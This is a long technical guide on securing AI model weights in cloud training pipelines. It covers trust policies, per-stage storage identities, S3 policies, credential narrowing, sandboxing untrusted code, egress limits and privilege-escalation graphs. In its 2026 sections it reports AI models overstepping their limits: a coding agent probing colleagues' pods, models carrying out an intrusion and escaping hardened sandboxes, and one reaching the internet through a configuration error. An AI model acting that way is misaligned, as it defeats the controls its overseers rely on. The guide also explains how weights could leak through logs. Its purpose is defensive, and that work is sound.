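The most common mistake is probably a trust policy that accepts too many subjects. For issuers that many companies share, such as GitHub, AWS now rejects a new trust policy that doesn't check who the token was issued to. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* describes how AWS began doing this after 2023, when researchers found company roles that any GitHub user could assume. According to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, AWS doesn't require this check when the issuer belongs to a single organization, as a lab's own cluster does. AWS also doesn't recheck existing policies until someone edits them.

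If the writer's trust policy omits the subject, every service account in the training cluster can assume the writer's role. A wildcard can be nearly as bad, because a policy that accepts every subject beginning with "system:serviceaccount:training:" admits any program in that namespace, which may be where researchers submit their jobs. A tool's settings can also cause this gap. In a template described in Gruntwork's *EKS IAM Role Assume Role Policy for Kubernetes Service Accounts*, leaving two settings empty admits all namespaces and all service accounts.

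trackr.live's *A Wildcard in Your OIDC Trust Policy Trusts Every Repo* describes a mistake that is harder to see. If an engineer's file contains two blocks of exact-match conditions, the second silently replaces the first. The file appears to restrict the subject, but the policy that AWS receives checks only the audience. A reviewer should therefore read the policy as it stands in AWS, not the file that produced it. The exchange also leaves evidence in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, which records the subject of each token. Any subject other than the checkpoint writer in the log for the writer's role shows that the policy is too wide.

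Without an audience check, a service that receives a token can use it to impersonate the sender elsewhere. For example, if a training job signs in to a monitoring service with its identity token, whoever runs that service could send the token to AWS and receive the job's credentials. The token's audience field names the intended recipient, but it prevents this misuse only if recipients check it. Red Hat says a recipient should reject any token meant for someone else. A program that uses one token file for several services is a warning sign. The lab can test its own setup by requesting a token for a made-up audience and trying to exchange it. If the exchange succeeds, nothing is checking the audience.

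The last mistake is letting ordinary pods use the node account through the metadata endpoint, a network address that programs on a cloud machine can query for facts such as the machine's name and region. The endpoint also provides credentials for the machine's own role. KubeDojo's *Module 5.3* gives the example of a web server that needs no cloud access. An attacker who breaks into it can still query the endpoint and gain access to everything the node's role can reach. Datadog Security Labs (2023) called relying on the node's role for pods' access "highly dangerous".

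An administrator can check whether pods can obtain the node's credentials by querying the node's metadata endpoint from an ordinary pod. A checkpoint read by the node's role in the storage log is also a sign of the problem, since only the writer's or evaluator's own role should appear there. Google's federation scheme hides the non-essential parts of the endpoint from programs, and on any cloud an administrator can use network rules to block pods from reaching it.

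If the endpoint gives out credentials for the service account that the example lab's 817 nodes share, the lab has this problem on every node. Giving the checkpoint writer its own identity wouldn't help much at first, because any program on a node could still use the shared account to reach all 361 copies. The lab has to move each program to its own identity, wait until the storage log shows no more reads by the shared account, and then remove that account's access to the weights.

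## Dividing access among training jobs, checkpoint writers and evaluators

It makes sense to divide the example lab's shared account by stage of work, because each stage reads and writes different files. The table below splits the training side into six identities for a run called run-042. The serving machines would get their own identity.

| Identity | Storage path | Allowed action |
|---|---|---|
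| Data loader | The run's folder of training data | Read and list |
| Trainer | None | None |
| Checkpoint writer | lab-checkpoints/run-042/ | Create new files |
| Restorer | The latest checkpoint in lab-checkpoints/run-042/ | Read |
| Evaluator | One checkpoint in lab-checkpoints/run-042/ | Read |
| | lab-scores/run-042/ | Create new files |
| Exporter | The checkpoint that the lab chose to release | Read |
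| | lab-release/ | Create new files |

The trainer needs no storage access if the loader hands it data and the writer takes the weights from it. No identity in the table can delete anything, because this lab keeps all its checkpoints. A lab that deletes old checkpoints should give delete permission to a separate cleanup identity.

The evaluator saves its scores in a different bucket, so someone who takes over an evaluation node can't alter a checkpoint that the lab might later release. The exporter is probably the most dangerous of the six, since it reads the finished model and writes the files used to serve users. The lab needs it only for releases and can disable its role the rest of the time.

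The lab has to run the programs separately as well as create the six roles. A Kubernetes pod has only one service account, so a checkpoint writer in the same pod as the trainer normally shares the trainer's identity. The lab can put the writer in its own pod on the same node and pass the weights through the node's local disk. SPIRE can also distinguish two programs in one pod if they run under different user IDs.

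### A policy for the checkpoint writer

This policy is for S3, AWS's file storage service. An administrator attaches it to the bucket lab-checkpoints.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "SaveThisRun",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/checkpoint-writer"},
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/run-042/*"
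    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoOverwriting",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/checkpoint-writer"},
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/*",
      "Condition": {
        "Null": {"s3:if-none-match": "true"},
        "Bool": {"s3:ObjectCreationOperation": "true"}
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoOtherFolders",
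      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/checkpoint-writer"},
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "NotResource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/run-042/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NothingButSaving",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/checkpoint-writer"},
      "NotAction": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": [
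        "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints",
        "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/*"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

"SaveThisRun" lets the writer save files in its own run's folder. "NoOverwriting" rejects any save without the If-None-Match header, which makes S3 save a file only if the bucket has no file of that name. Programs upload large files in parts, and the requests for individual parts can't carry the header, so the "Bool" line exempts them, as AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* instructs. S3 instead checks for an existing file of that name when the writer asks it to assemble the parts. "NoOtherFolders" keeps the writer out of other runs' folders. "NothingButSaving" bans every other action in the bucket, including reading, listing and deleting.

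The first statement would be enough if no other policy gave the writer access. The three denials are there in case one does, because they override any grant in another policy (AWS, *Policy evaluation logic*).

AWS added the option to require the header in 2024 (*Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations*), so older templates won't include that requirement. Google Cloud doesn't need the header because replacing a file there requires both the create and the delete permission, so an account that can only create files can't overwrite any.

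The ban on overwriting can break a training job that restarts after a crash. Suppose the 512 nodes each save a piece of a checkpoint, and the job crashes after 300 pieces. The restarted job repeats the same training steps and tries to save all 512 pieces under the same names, and S3 rejects 300 of them. Putting a new attempt number in the folder name at each restart solves this. The writer also can't rename files, because S3 renames a file by copying it and deleting the original, and AWS doesn't support copying into a folder that requires the header. Some checkpoint libraries save under a temporary name and then rename, so the lab should test its own library before the run starts.

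The lab can test the policy in a few minutes by signing in as the writer. Saving a new file should work, but overwriting it, deleting it, reading it, listing the bucket and saving into run-041 should all fail.

### Writing without reading, and restarts

The checkpoint writer can't read back the checkpoints it saves. It doesn't need read access to avoid overwriting them, because the If-None-Match check requires only permission to save, according to AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes*. Someone who steals the writer's credential can fill the folder with junk but can't download a model.

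This protects less against someone who controls the training nodes, since those nodes hold the current weights in memory. It still stops that person from accessing earlier checkpoints or any other run.

Write-only access stops working when a training job crashes, because the restarted job has to load its last checkpoint. The easy fix is to let the writer read its own folder, but that gives it standing read access to up to 360 checkpoints just to handle a few restarts. There are two better fixes.

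One is the separate restorer identity in the table. A small program runs under that identity before training starts, copies the checkpoint to the node's disk and exits. The program needs its own pod because a container that runs at startup inside the trainer's pod shares the trainer's service account.

A lab can instead, or in addition, limit the restorer to reading the latest checkpoint. If the restorer can read every checkpoint from the run, then by the end of the run 184,320 of the 184,832 pairs counted earlier for the training nodes are open whenever the restorer is running. If it can read only the latest checkpoint, 512 are open. A policy can match a file's name but can't identify the newest file, so the scheduler has to name the checkpoint at each restart. The scheduler should probably name the last two, in case the crash damaged the latest one.

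A restorer also limits when the weights are readable. If the 720-hour run restarts ten times and each restore credential lasts an hour, the training side can read checkpoints from storage for 10 of those hours.

Some software doesn't work with partial access. Cloudera's *Accessing Cloud Data*, an older manual for a widely used storage connector, warned that the connector supported only read-only or full access. With anything in between, a rename might copy some of the files and then fail. When an upload in parts is encrypted with a customer's key, AWS's *CreateMultipartUpload* requires the writer to have permission to decrypt with that key, so the bucket's policy has to keep the writer from reading.

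### Versioning and write-once storage

The checkpoint writer's policy restricts only that identity, so others may still be able to damage the checkpoints. With versioning turned on, the lab can undo overwrites and ordinary deletions, because S3 keeps the old version when a file is overwritten and only adds a marker that hides the file when it is deleted. But anyone with permission to delete specific versions can still permanently delete them.

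Write-once storage prevents that for a set period. S3's version, Object Lock, works only in buckets with versioning and has two modes, which AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes:

- In governance mode, people with a special permission can delete a locked version early. AWS's web console sends the override automatically for anyone who has that permission, so an administrator could delete a "locked" checkpoint without noticing the lock.
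- In compliance mode, nobody can delete a locked version before the period ends, not even the account's root user. The only way out is to delete the whole AWS account.

A mistyped retention period can be expensive in compliance mode. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the example lab's 720 TB of checkpoints would cost $14,400 a month. If an engineer typed ten years instead of ten days, the lab would owe about $1.7 million for files it no longer wanted. A bucket policy can cap the retention period, and AWS suggests testing a period in governance mode first. Governance mode is probably enough for most checkpoints if no program in the pipeline has the override permission.

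Object Lock protects one version of a file, but anyone who can save under the same name can add a newer version, and an evaluator that requests the file by name will get that one. Requiring the If-None-Match header prevents this only if deletion is also banned, because S3 allows the name to be reused once a delete marker hides the file. The evaluator and the exporter should therefore request the specific version that the writer recorded when it saved the file, or check the file against a stored hash (a short fingerprint of its contents). Neither check helps if a compromised trainer produced a bad checkpoint.

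### One identity per stage, per project or per run

A lab with many runs has to decide how finely to divide its identities. Suppose the example lab does ten runs like run-042, five in each of two projects, and keeps all 3,600 checkpoints. The table shows what a thief would get by stealing the credential that an evaluator uses:

| Scheme | Identities | Checkpoints the thief can read | Can the thief also add checkpoints? |
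|---|---|---|---|
| One per stage | 6 | 3,600 | No |
| One per project | 2 | 1,800 | Yes |
| One per run | 10 | 360 | Yes |
| One per stage and run | 60 | 360 | No |

One identity per project is the simplest scheme and seems to be the weakest. It keeps projects apart, but every program in a project has the same permissions. One identity per run limits a theft to one model, but it doesn't stop a compromised evaluator from planting a checkpoint, because the evaluator and the checkpoint writer share an account.

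Combining stage and run is the safest scheme in the table, but it requires creating six identities for each run and removing them afterwards. Platforms may also limit the number of identities; Google Cloud, for example, allows at most 20 custom service accounts per project, region and service on its AI platform, which is enough for three runs at a time if all six stages use it. A lab can avoid most of the work of creating and removing identities by keeping one role per stage and narrowing each credential to a single run when issuing it.

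### Narrowing credentials at issue

AWS lets whoever requests temporary credentials attach a session policy, an extra policy that applies only to those credentials. They can then do only what the role's policy and the session policy both allow. For example, the evaluator's role may read every checkpoint, and the scheduler may attach a session policy for checkpoint 360 that also mentions deletion by mistake:

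| | Read checkpoint 360 | Read other checkpoints | Delete checkpoint 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role's policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Session policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resulting credential | Yes | No | No |

The mistake does no harm, because a session policy can't add rights. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives a similar example of a role that can read, save and delete files, with a session policy that leaves out deletion. AWS limits session policies to 2,048 characters, which is plenty to name one or two checkpoints.

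Google's equivalent is the credential access boundary. A program gets an ordinary access token for a service account and exchanges it for a second token that works only within the boundary. According to Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview*, a boundary can have up to ten rules. Each rule specifies a bucket and the maximum permissions the token can have there, and can limit the token to files whose names start with a given prefix.

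A request to list files names the bucket, not a file, so a rule that checks only file names will let an evaluator open its checkpoint but not list the folder. To allow listing, the rule also has to check the requested prefix. An engineer who doesn't know this may well give up and allow access to the whole bucket.

Boundaries work only for Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service. For other services, Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* suggests creating several service accounts instead.

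On either cloud, narrowing a job's credentials achieves little if the job requests them itself, because whoever controls the job can leave out the session policy or keep the original token. A separate program therefore has to hold the broad access and give each job a narrowed credential. Google calls this program a token broker in the documentation for its sign-in library. The broker must keep running while jobs need to renew their credentials. Because it has access to every run, the lab should guard it more closely than any identity it serves.

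### What SageMaker and Vertex AI jobs can do by default

Many companies train models on managed services such as AWS's SageMaker, where the cloud provider runs the machines. SageMaker jobs run under an execution role. When a customer creates this role in the web console, AWS automatically attaches the AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* explains that the policy lets jobs read, save and delete files only where the bucket or file name contains "sagemaker" or "aws-glue".

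The default policy grants narrower access than its name suggests, but that access depends on how people name things. If an engineer names a folder "sagemaker-checkpoints", every job with the default policy can read and delete what is in it. The policy also lets a job list the contents of any bucket, so the job can see the names of all the lab's checkpoints, even those it can't read.

When a job fails because its bucket has the wrong name, somebody may respond by granting the job access to all of S3. AWS's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors* covers wrong bucket names as a common complaint.

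AWS's *IAM for SageMaker training plans* describes the default policy as mainly for experimentation and strongly recommends custom policies for production. An older AWS white paper, *Identity and access management*, recommends separate roles for notebooks, data processing, training and model hosting. AWS now marks the paper as historical, but this advice still holds.

AWS's sample policies for training jobs first grant access to every bucket, then show a version limited to the job's input and output paths. Even the limited version lets the job write to its input path, so a compromised job could alter its own training data. The lab can fix this by splitting the policy statement in two, one allowing reads from the input path and the other allowing writes to the output path.

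By default, Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) runs every custom training job in a project under the same service agent, so a job has the agent's permissions, not those of the person who submitted it. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, a service agent's permissions can include reading all of the project's Cloud Storage files. XM Cyber, a security company, found that the default agent for training code could also write to the project's storage.

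Google's remedy is to let the customer attach a custom service account to each job, replacing the default agent for that job. This works for training and for models that answer requests live. In batch inference, where a model works through a stored set of inputs, Google's own agent still reads and writes the storage even if the customer has attached a custom account. A lab that evaluates its models with batch jobs could easily believe, mistakenly, that it had narrowed access.

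The defaults for live serving are better. Google's default account for a custom model can read that model's files, and Google tells customers not to rely on it for anything else.

### How narrow access comes undone

Most labs have a shared scratch bucket where any job can save and read temporary files, and this can undo the division of access. If the exporter writes a half-converted copy of the model there, every identity with access to the bucket can read the finished weights, even if the checkpoint bucket's policy denies it access. Each identity should have its own scratch folder, which the storage service empties automatically after a few days.

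A default account left in place does similar damage. If the lab creates all six identities but one old evaluation script doesn't specify an account, the script keeps running under the default agent, and nobody notices because it works. Removing the default agent's storage rights will expose the problem by making the script fail, so this is preferably done when no release depends on the script.

Rights granted on a whole project are harder to see. On Google Cloud, a bucket inherits every grant made on its project, and a narrow policy on the bucket doesn't cancel them. An evaluator with a reader role on the project can read every checkpoint in it, along with any bucket added later. Google Cloud also notes that when one user registers a model on the AI platform, every other authorized user in the project can access, change and delete it. Moving the checkpoints to their own project, with project-wide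 grants only for a few administrators, removes most of this inherited access.

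## Limiting what submitted code inherits from a training job

A narrow role for each stage limits what a job can do with the weights, but it doesn't limit who can use the job. Any code that runs inside a job can use the job's credentials. If 60 researchers at the example lab can submit evaluation scripts, all 60 can read whatever the evaluator can read, even if the checkpoint bucket's policy lists none of them.

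Even if all 60 submitters are honest, their jobs also run code they didn't write. A short training script often imports dozens of public libraries, and each can do whatever the script can. According to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026), a malicious library that a customer installs by accident could read the training data and send it to a remote machine.

Model files can also run code. A checkpoint format that holds only numbers can't carry code, but a model also comes with configuration files, which the format doesn't cover. VPNCentral's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* describes a flaw in Transformers, a popular library for loading models, that let a configuration file run code on the machine that loaded it. Hugging Face, which maintains the library, has fixed the flaw.

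Researchers also work in notebooks, web pages where they type code that runs immediately on the cluster. A notebook server may stay up for weeks under one account, and anyone who can open it can use that account. An AI coding agent may write and run hundreds of scripts in a night under whatever account it started with, and people probably read few of them beforehand.

### Running a job with its submitter's rights

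If a job has only the rights of the person who submitted it, nobody gains access by submitting code. Slurm, a job scheduler common on research clusters, runs each job under the submitter's Linux user ID, so on a shared file system the job can open only the files that person can open. This doesn't help if jobs reach a storage bucket through the node's shared account.

For access to storage buckets, the scheduler can request temporary credentials for the submitter's own role instead of a shared role. It has to take the submitter's name from their sign-in, since anyone can type a colleague's name into a job form.

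An AI agent that runs under its owner's account has no more access than the owner does. OpenAI found that one of its internal coding agents had explored its owner's other pods without good reason and had tried and failed to get into other employees' pods.

The submitter's account may open far more than the job needs, though, and a malicious library would get all of it. It is safer to give the job only the rights that the submitter and the project both have:

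| Resource | Researcher | Project | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-042 checkpoints | Read | Read | Read |
| Another project's checkpoints | Read | None | None |
| Researcher's private files | Read and write | None | None |
| Licensed training data | None | Read | None |

On AWS, the scheduler can restrict a job to the submitting researcher's rights by requesting the project's role with a session policy that lists those rights. AWS limits session policies to 2,048 characters, which may be too few for a researcher with access to forty folders.

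The job in the table can't read the licensed data because the researcher can't. If the researcher needs to train on that data, having the separate data loader pass it to the job is better than giving the researcher direct access.

Running a job with its submitter's rights is harder for long runs, because the submitter may change teams or leave the company before a month-long run ends. If the job loses its rights when the submitter does, 512 nodes could sit idle at $8,192 an hour. The lab is probably better off giving a run that size its own identity, with a named owner, and using submitters' rights only for experiments, notebooks and evaluations. It also has to record who submitted each job and control who can launch one under a role stronger than their own.

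None of this protects the weights from people who are already allowed to read them, or from the code those people run. If a researcher can read run-042, so can every library their script imports.

### Letting only reviewed code use a sensitive identity

Google checks the code in a job as well as the person who submits it. On Borg, its internal cluster manager, a system called Binary Authorization for Borg decides which code may run under which identity. Google (2019) said the system's primary purpose was to limit a malicious insider's ability to run an unauthorized job that could access user data. The check also covers an outsider who has taken over an employee's account and an employee who has more access than intended.

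Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how a change to a program gets into production:

1. An engineer changes the code, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves the change.
2. An isolated build system turns the source code into a program. It also signs a record of the sources, dependencies and settings that went into the build, with a hash of the result. Google calls this record provenance.
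3. Someone responsible for the service submits a job to run the program under the service's identity. Nobody else may deploy jobs under that identity.
4. Borg's central controller checks the job's code and configuration against the policy for that identity.
5. If the job passes, the controller issues the certificate that the job will use to prove its identity to other services. If it fails, the job doesn't start.

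The controller makes the check in step 4 even when the person submitting the job is authorized to deploy it. An engineer who runs a service can therefore restart it or move it to a new version, but can't run a private script under the service's identity.

Each identity has its own policy, and changing that policy requires a reviewed code change. The default policy has three requirements. Google must be able to trace the program back to its source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months. The program must come from code in the company's main repository, which generally means that someone reviewed it. The configuration, including any options the engineer types when launching the program, must go through the same process. Otherwise, someone could run a reviewed export program with a different output folder.

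Google's check can also catch the tampered library that SPIRE's conditions would miss, because it ties the identity to specific code and the build record lists that code's dependencies. If an engineer added the library outside the build system, the program wouldn't match its record.

Google's system rechecks running jobs at least once a day, in case a policy has changed since they started. When it finds a job that no longer complies, it notifies the service's owners and leaves the job running. In an emergency, an engineer can skip the launch check by setting a flag and writing a justification. The system then saves a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the identity.

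An alert is a good deterrent for most services, since the engineer knows that two teams will see the launch. It is a weaker deterrent for weights, because a thief can copy the example lab's model in six minutes. For identities that can read weights, the lab should require a second person to approve the emergency launch before it happens.

Google acknowledges two gaps that are important for AI labs. It often can't review changes to outside code as closely as changes to its own, and most machine-learning programs depend on outside code. It also makes an exception for the iterative development of machine-learning code, which it says is poorly suited to human review before deployment. Google says it has other controls to compensate but doesn't name them.

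The exception is understandable. Suppose the example lab's researchers change and resubmit 200 scripts a day, and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 67 hours a day, the full working time of about eight engineers, and researchers would wait hours to test a one-line change. The checkpoint writer, restorer and exporter are small programs that rarely change, so the lab can review every version. If only those three can open the checkpoint and release buckets, researchers can change their training scripts as often as they like. The evaluator is harder to fit into this plan because it reads weights and its code changes constantly.

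Google says adopting such a system was easier because it already had one main source repository, one build system and a habit of code review. It began with a few service owners who volunteered, and made the check mandatory later. A lab where each team builds its own containers would have to standardize its builds first.

Google also offers a version to customers of its Kubernetes service. Google's *Deploy only what you trust* introduced it as a way to ensure that only signed and authorized images get into a cluster (an image is the packaged file from which a container starts). A lab can easily defeat a check on images by accident. If it approves a general-purpose image that runs whatever script it finds in a shared folder, the image will pass the check whatever the script does. A notebook image has the same problem, because its purpose is to run unreviewed code. The lab should therefore refuse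 such images for any identity that can read weights, and stop people from opening a shell inside the containers it admits.

### Keeping the credentials out of the job

A trainer can save checkpoints without holding storage credentials if it hands the files to a helper process that has the credentials and whose only service is saving checkpoints. The example lab's checkpoint writer can be that helper, since it already runs in its own pod and reads the weights from the node's local disk.

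How much this protects depends on what the trainer can ask for. If the request includes a destination, any code in the trainer can choose where the weights go. A safer helper would follow these rules:

- It accepts only a step number, and works out the bucket, folder and file name itself.
- It reads ordinary files from one folder and refuses links to files elsewhere. Otherwise code in the trainer could point it at its own credentials file, and the helper would upload that.
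- It refuses files of the wrong size. In the example lab, each node's share of a 2 TB checkpoint is about 3.9 GB.
- It refuses to save much more often than the planned two hours, apart from a few extra saves after a restart.

AWS's SageMaker offers a ready-made version of this, called network isolation, which customers have to turn on for each training job or model. The container that runs the customer's code then gets no AWS credentials and can't make outgoing connections, even to S3. When a job uses several machines, their containers can connect only to each other. AWS says that its own processes on the machines use the job's execution role to download the data and make it available to the container.

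The main drawback of isolation is that some software doesn't work without direct access to storage. AWS lists two of its own containers that can't run in isolation for this reason, one of them for reinforcement learning. Researchers also can't install a missing package or fetch another dataset mid-run, so they have to prepare everything in advance. This is inconvenient for experiments but reasonable for a month-long run, which shouldn't be downloading new code anyway.

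If the helper runs on the same node as the trainer, someone with administrator rights there can take its credentials from memory. The helper also can't verify the contents of what the trainer gives it, so it will save a corrupted checkpoint of the right size.

Read access is harder to limit, because a job that loads the weights has a copy of them. For evaluation, the lab can have a reviewed program load the checkpoint and run the model, while the researcher's script only sends prompts and receives answers. All 60 researchers could then test the model without their scripts being able to open the checkpoint file. This also solves most of the evaluator's review problem, since the program that holds the weights can stay the same while the tests change.

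Some research can't work this way. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside, needs access to the model's internal activity and often its weights. A lab should list the jobs that need the weights and apply its strictest controls to them.

### Running untrusted code where there is little to steal

Evaluating a model's coding ability requires running code that it has just written, which nobody can review beforehand. If that code runs on one of the example lab's four evaluation nodes, it shares a machine with the evaluator's credentials and a full copy of the weights. The lab could instead run the code on separate nodes that have neither.

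Leaving credentials out of a training job is not enough to limit what submitted code can reach. A container normally shares the operating system kernel with the rest of the node, so code that breaks out of the container may reach everything on the machine. The lab therefore has to remove sensitive access from the whole node. The node's account should have no rights to storage, and SPIRE's registration entries should assign the node no sensitive identities. The lab should also check the rights of any log collectors and cluster controllers that run there, and keep other teams' jobs off these nodes because those jobs carry their own credentials.

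A virtual machine gives stronger separation than a container because it runs its own operating system, so code that breaks out of the program still has to break out of the virtual machine.

Dedicated nodes cost money even when idle. If the coding tests needed accelerators, two eight-chip nodes reserved for 30 days would cost about $23,000 at $2 per chip per hour. Most of these tests can run on ordinary processors, which are much cheaper.

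The usual weakness of isolated nodes is what they can still reach over the network, such as a shared file system, an internal package server or the job scheduler. A node without credentials isn't isolated if code on it can submit a job that runs elsewhere under the evaluator's account.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI changed in 2026

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder running code on a data-processing worker obtained cloud and cluster credentials in July 2026.

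Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the code run, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also tightened its admission controls, which decide what may run on a cluster, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The precautionary replacement shows how far the damage from one worker can spread, because a company that isn't sure what an intruder copied has to assume they copied everything within reach. These steps are sensible, but Hugging Face didn't say whether it had reduced what a data-processing worker can reach, which would probably do the most to limit the damage from a repeat.

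OpenAI had more to change, because its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal evaluation. It first paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires stronger sandboxes (closed-off environments) for model-written code and any other untrusted code. It also requires them for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, which many labs would probably overlook. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

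In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that high-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two separate layers of network controls surround each sandbox, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network limits. OpenAI designed the system on the assumption that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or node.

OpenAI said the work had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". On August 18, a significant number of workloads still did not meet the new standard, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

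In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

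A lab that tests its strongest models should assume that some code will escape its sandbox, and should keep anything worth stealing off the underlying node. Few labs run untrusted code this capable, and a compromised library or a careless script would probably not escape a hardened virtual machine.

### Limiting what can leave

A job that must read the weights also has to produce output, and code inside it can hide weights in any output it is allowed to send. Even with SageMaker's network isolation turned on, AWS still passes a container's logs and metrics to its monitoring service, so the code can write pieces of the model into log lines.

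The lab can start by restricting which network destinations a job can reach. OpenAI now limits outgoing connections from its research clusters to approved destinations, and Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that models in training use a stored copy of the web. The list of approved destinations has to be specific, because allowing all of S3 allows every S3 customer's buckets, including any that a thief controls. AWS lets customers attach a policy to their network's private connection to S3 so that it reaches only their own organization's buckets.

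Limits on volume matter as well, because thieves can also use approved destinations. The example lab's 350 GB of weights would shrink to 88 GB if a thief compressed them to half a byte per number. The table shows how long it would take to send them out through the logs of all 512 training nodes:

| Limit on logs | Full weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second per node | 11 minutes | 3 minutes |
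| 1 GB per day per node | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 10 GB per day for the whole job | 35 days | 9 days |
| 2 GB per day for the whole job | 175 days | 44 days |

The limit on log output has to apply to the whole job, because a limit of 1 MB per second on each node would let 512 nodes send 512 MB per second, which hardly slows a thief down. If the whole job can log 2 GB a day, each node can log about 4 MB, which should be enough if one node reports progress and the others report only errors. The nodes can keep longer logs on their own disks for engineers to read after a crash.

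Checkpoint traffic should be counted separately from other traffic. The training job sends 24 TB of checkpoints to storage every day, so an alarm on total traffic would probably miss an extra 350 GB, an increase of about 1.5%.

The limit should also block traffic automatically. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system raising a flag, and gave them up to 30 more to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. A thief could copy the example lab's weights several times in that hour. By November, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI's system paused the work automatically if a model reached the internet.

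Evaluators are easier to limit because the scores they output are small. If the lab caps each evaluation's output at 10 MB, a thief would need about 8,750 evaluations to get even the compressed weights out. The exporter and fine-tuning jobs can't have such a cap because they are meant to output a complete model, so the lab has to rely on reviewed code and a fixed destination.

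## Closing the paths by which one identity becomes another

An identity's effective access is everything it can reach, either directly or by becoming another identity. A list of accounts with direct read access to the weights therefore leaves out any account that can become one of them. Suppose a notebook account has no storage rights but can start a job under the evaluator's account. It can then read whatever the evaluator can, and a review of the notebook account's storage permissions won't show this.

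One identity can become another by impersonation or by role passing, which means launching a job or service that runs under a role the first identity doesn't hold.

### The rights that matter on each platform

An identity A can become an identity B in these cases:

| Platform and method | What A needs |
|---|---|
| AWS, assuming a role | B's trust policy admits A, or admits A's whole account and A's own policy allows it |
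| AWS, passing a role | A may pass role B to a service and launch something there, and B's trust policy admits the service |
| Google Cloud, attaching a service account | A may act as B and may create a machine, function or job |
| Google Cloud, minting credentials | A may create tokens or keys for B, or sign data as B |
| Azure, attaching a managed identity | A may assign B and may modify a resource that can carry it |
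| Kubernetes | A may create pods in the namespace that holds B, or request tokens for B |

On AWS, if a role's trust policy admits a whole account, anyone who can write permission policies in that account can decide who assumes the role. Role passing is easier to overlook. In an example from AWS, Alice has no S3 permissions but can pass a role that has them to a service, which can then work with S3 files on her behalf. Most services need the role passed only once, at setup, so an identity that can change an existing function's code can use that function's role without the right to pass roles.

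Google Cloud divides the rights between two roles, according to its *Roles for service account authentication*. The Service Account User role lets someone attach an account to a machine, but creating tokens for the account requires the Service Account Token Creator role. A reviewer has to look for both, and for the broad Editor role, which can create permanent keys for service accounts. Permission to sign data as an account is also enough to get an access token for it. Through delegation, account A can get a token for account C if A has a delegation right on B and B can create tokens for C. A reviewer who lists only the accounts with token rights on C will miss A.

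The security boundary of an Azure managed identity is the resource it is attached to, according to Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions*. As on Google Cloud, people who can run code on a machine can use its identity even if they don't have permission to attach an identity themselves. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* advises administrators to check whether people could use an identity this way before giving them administrative access to a resource that runs code.

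In Kubernetes, anyone who can create pods in a namespace can act as any service account there, because a pod can run as any service account in its namespace. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* concludes that boundaries within a namespace are weak. With workload identity, the same right also gives access to the cloud roles attached to those service accounts. If a researcher at the example lab can create pods in the "training" namespace, they can run a pod as the checkpoint writer and get the writer's AWS role.

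### Searching backwards from the weights

These rights form a graph. Each identity is a node, and each right to become another identity is an edge from the first to the second. A reviewer could start at every account in turn and follow the edges forward, but it's quicker to start at the weights and search backwards:

1. List the identities that can read this copy of the weights directly. Include any that can edit the bucket's access rules.
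2. Find every identity with an edge to someone on the list and add it, noting the edge.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nobody.

In symbols, if D is the set of direct readers, the search computes

E₀ = D

Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ together with every A that can become some B in Eₖ

and stops when Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ. The final set holds everyone with effective access. The search always ends, because each round has to add at least one identity and there are only so many. It needs to look at each edge only once, so a computer can search a graph of several thousand identities in seconds. The round in which an identity first appears is the smallest number of steps it needs to reach the weights, and the notes from step 2 show the path.

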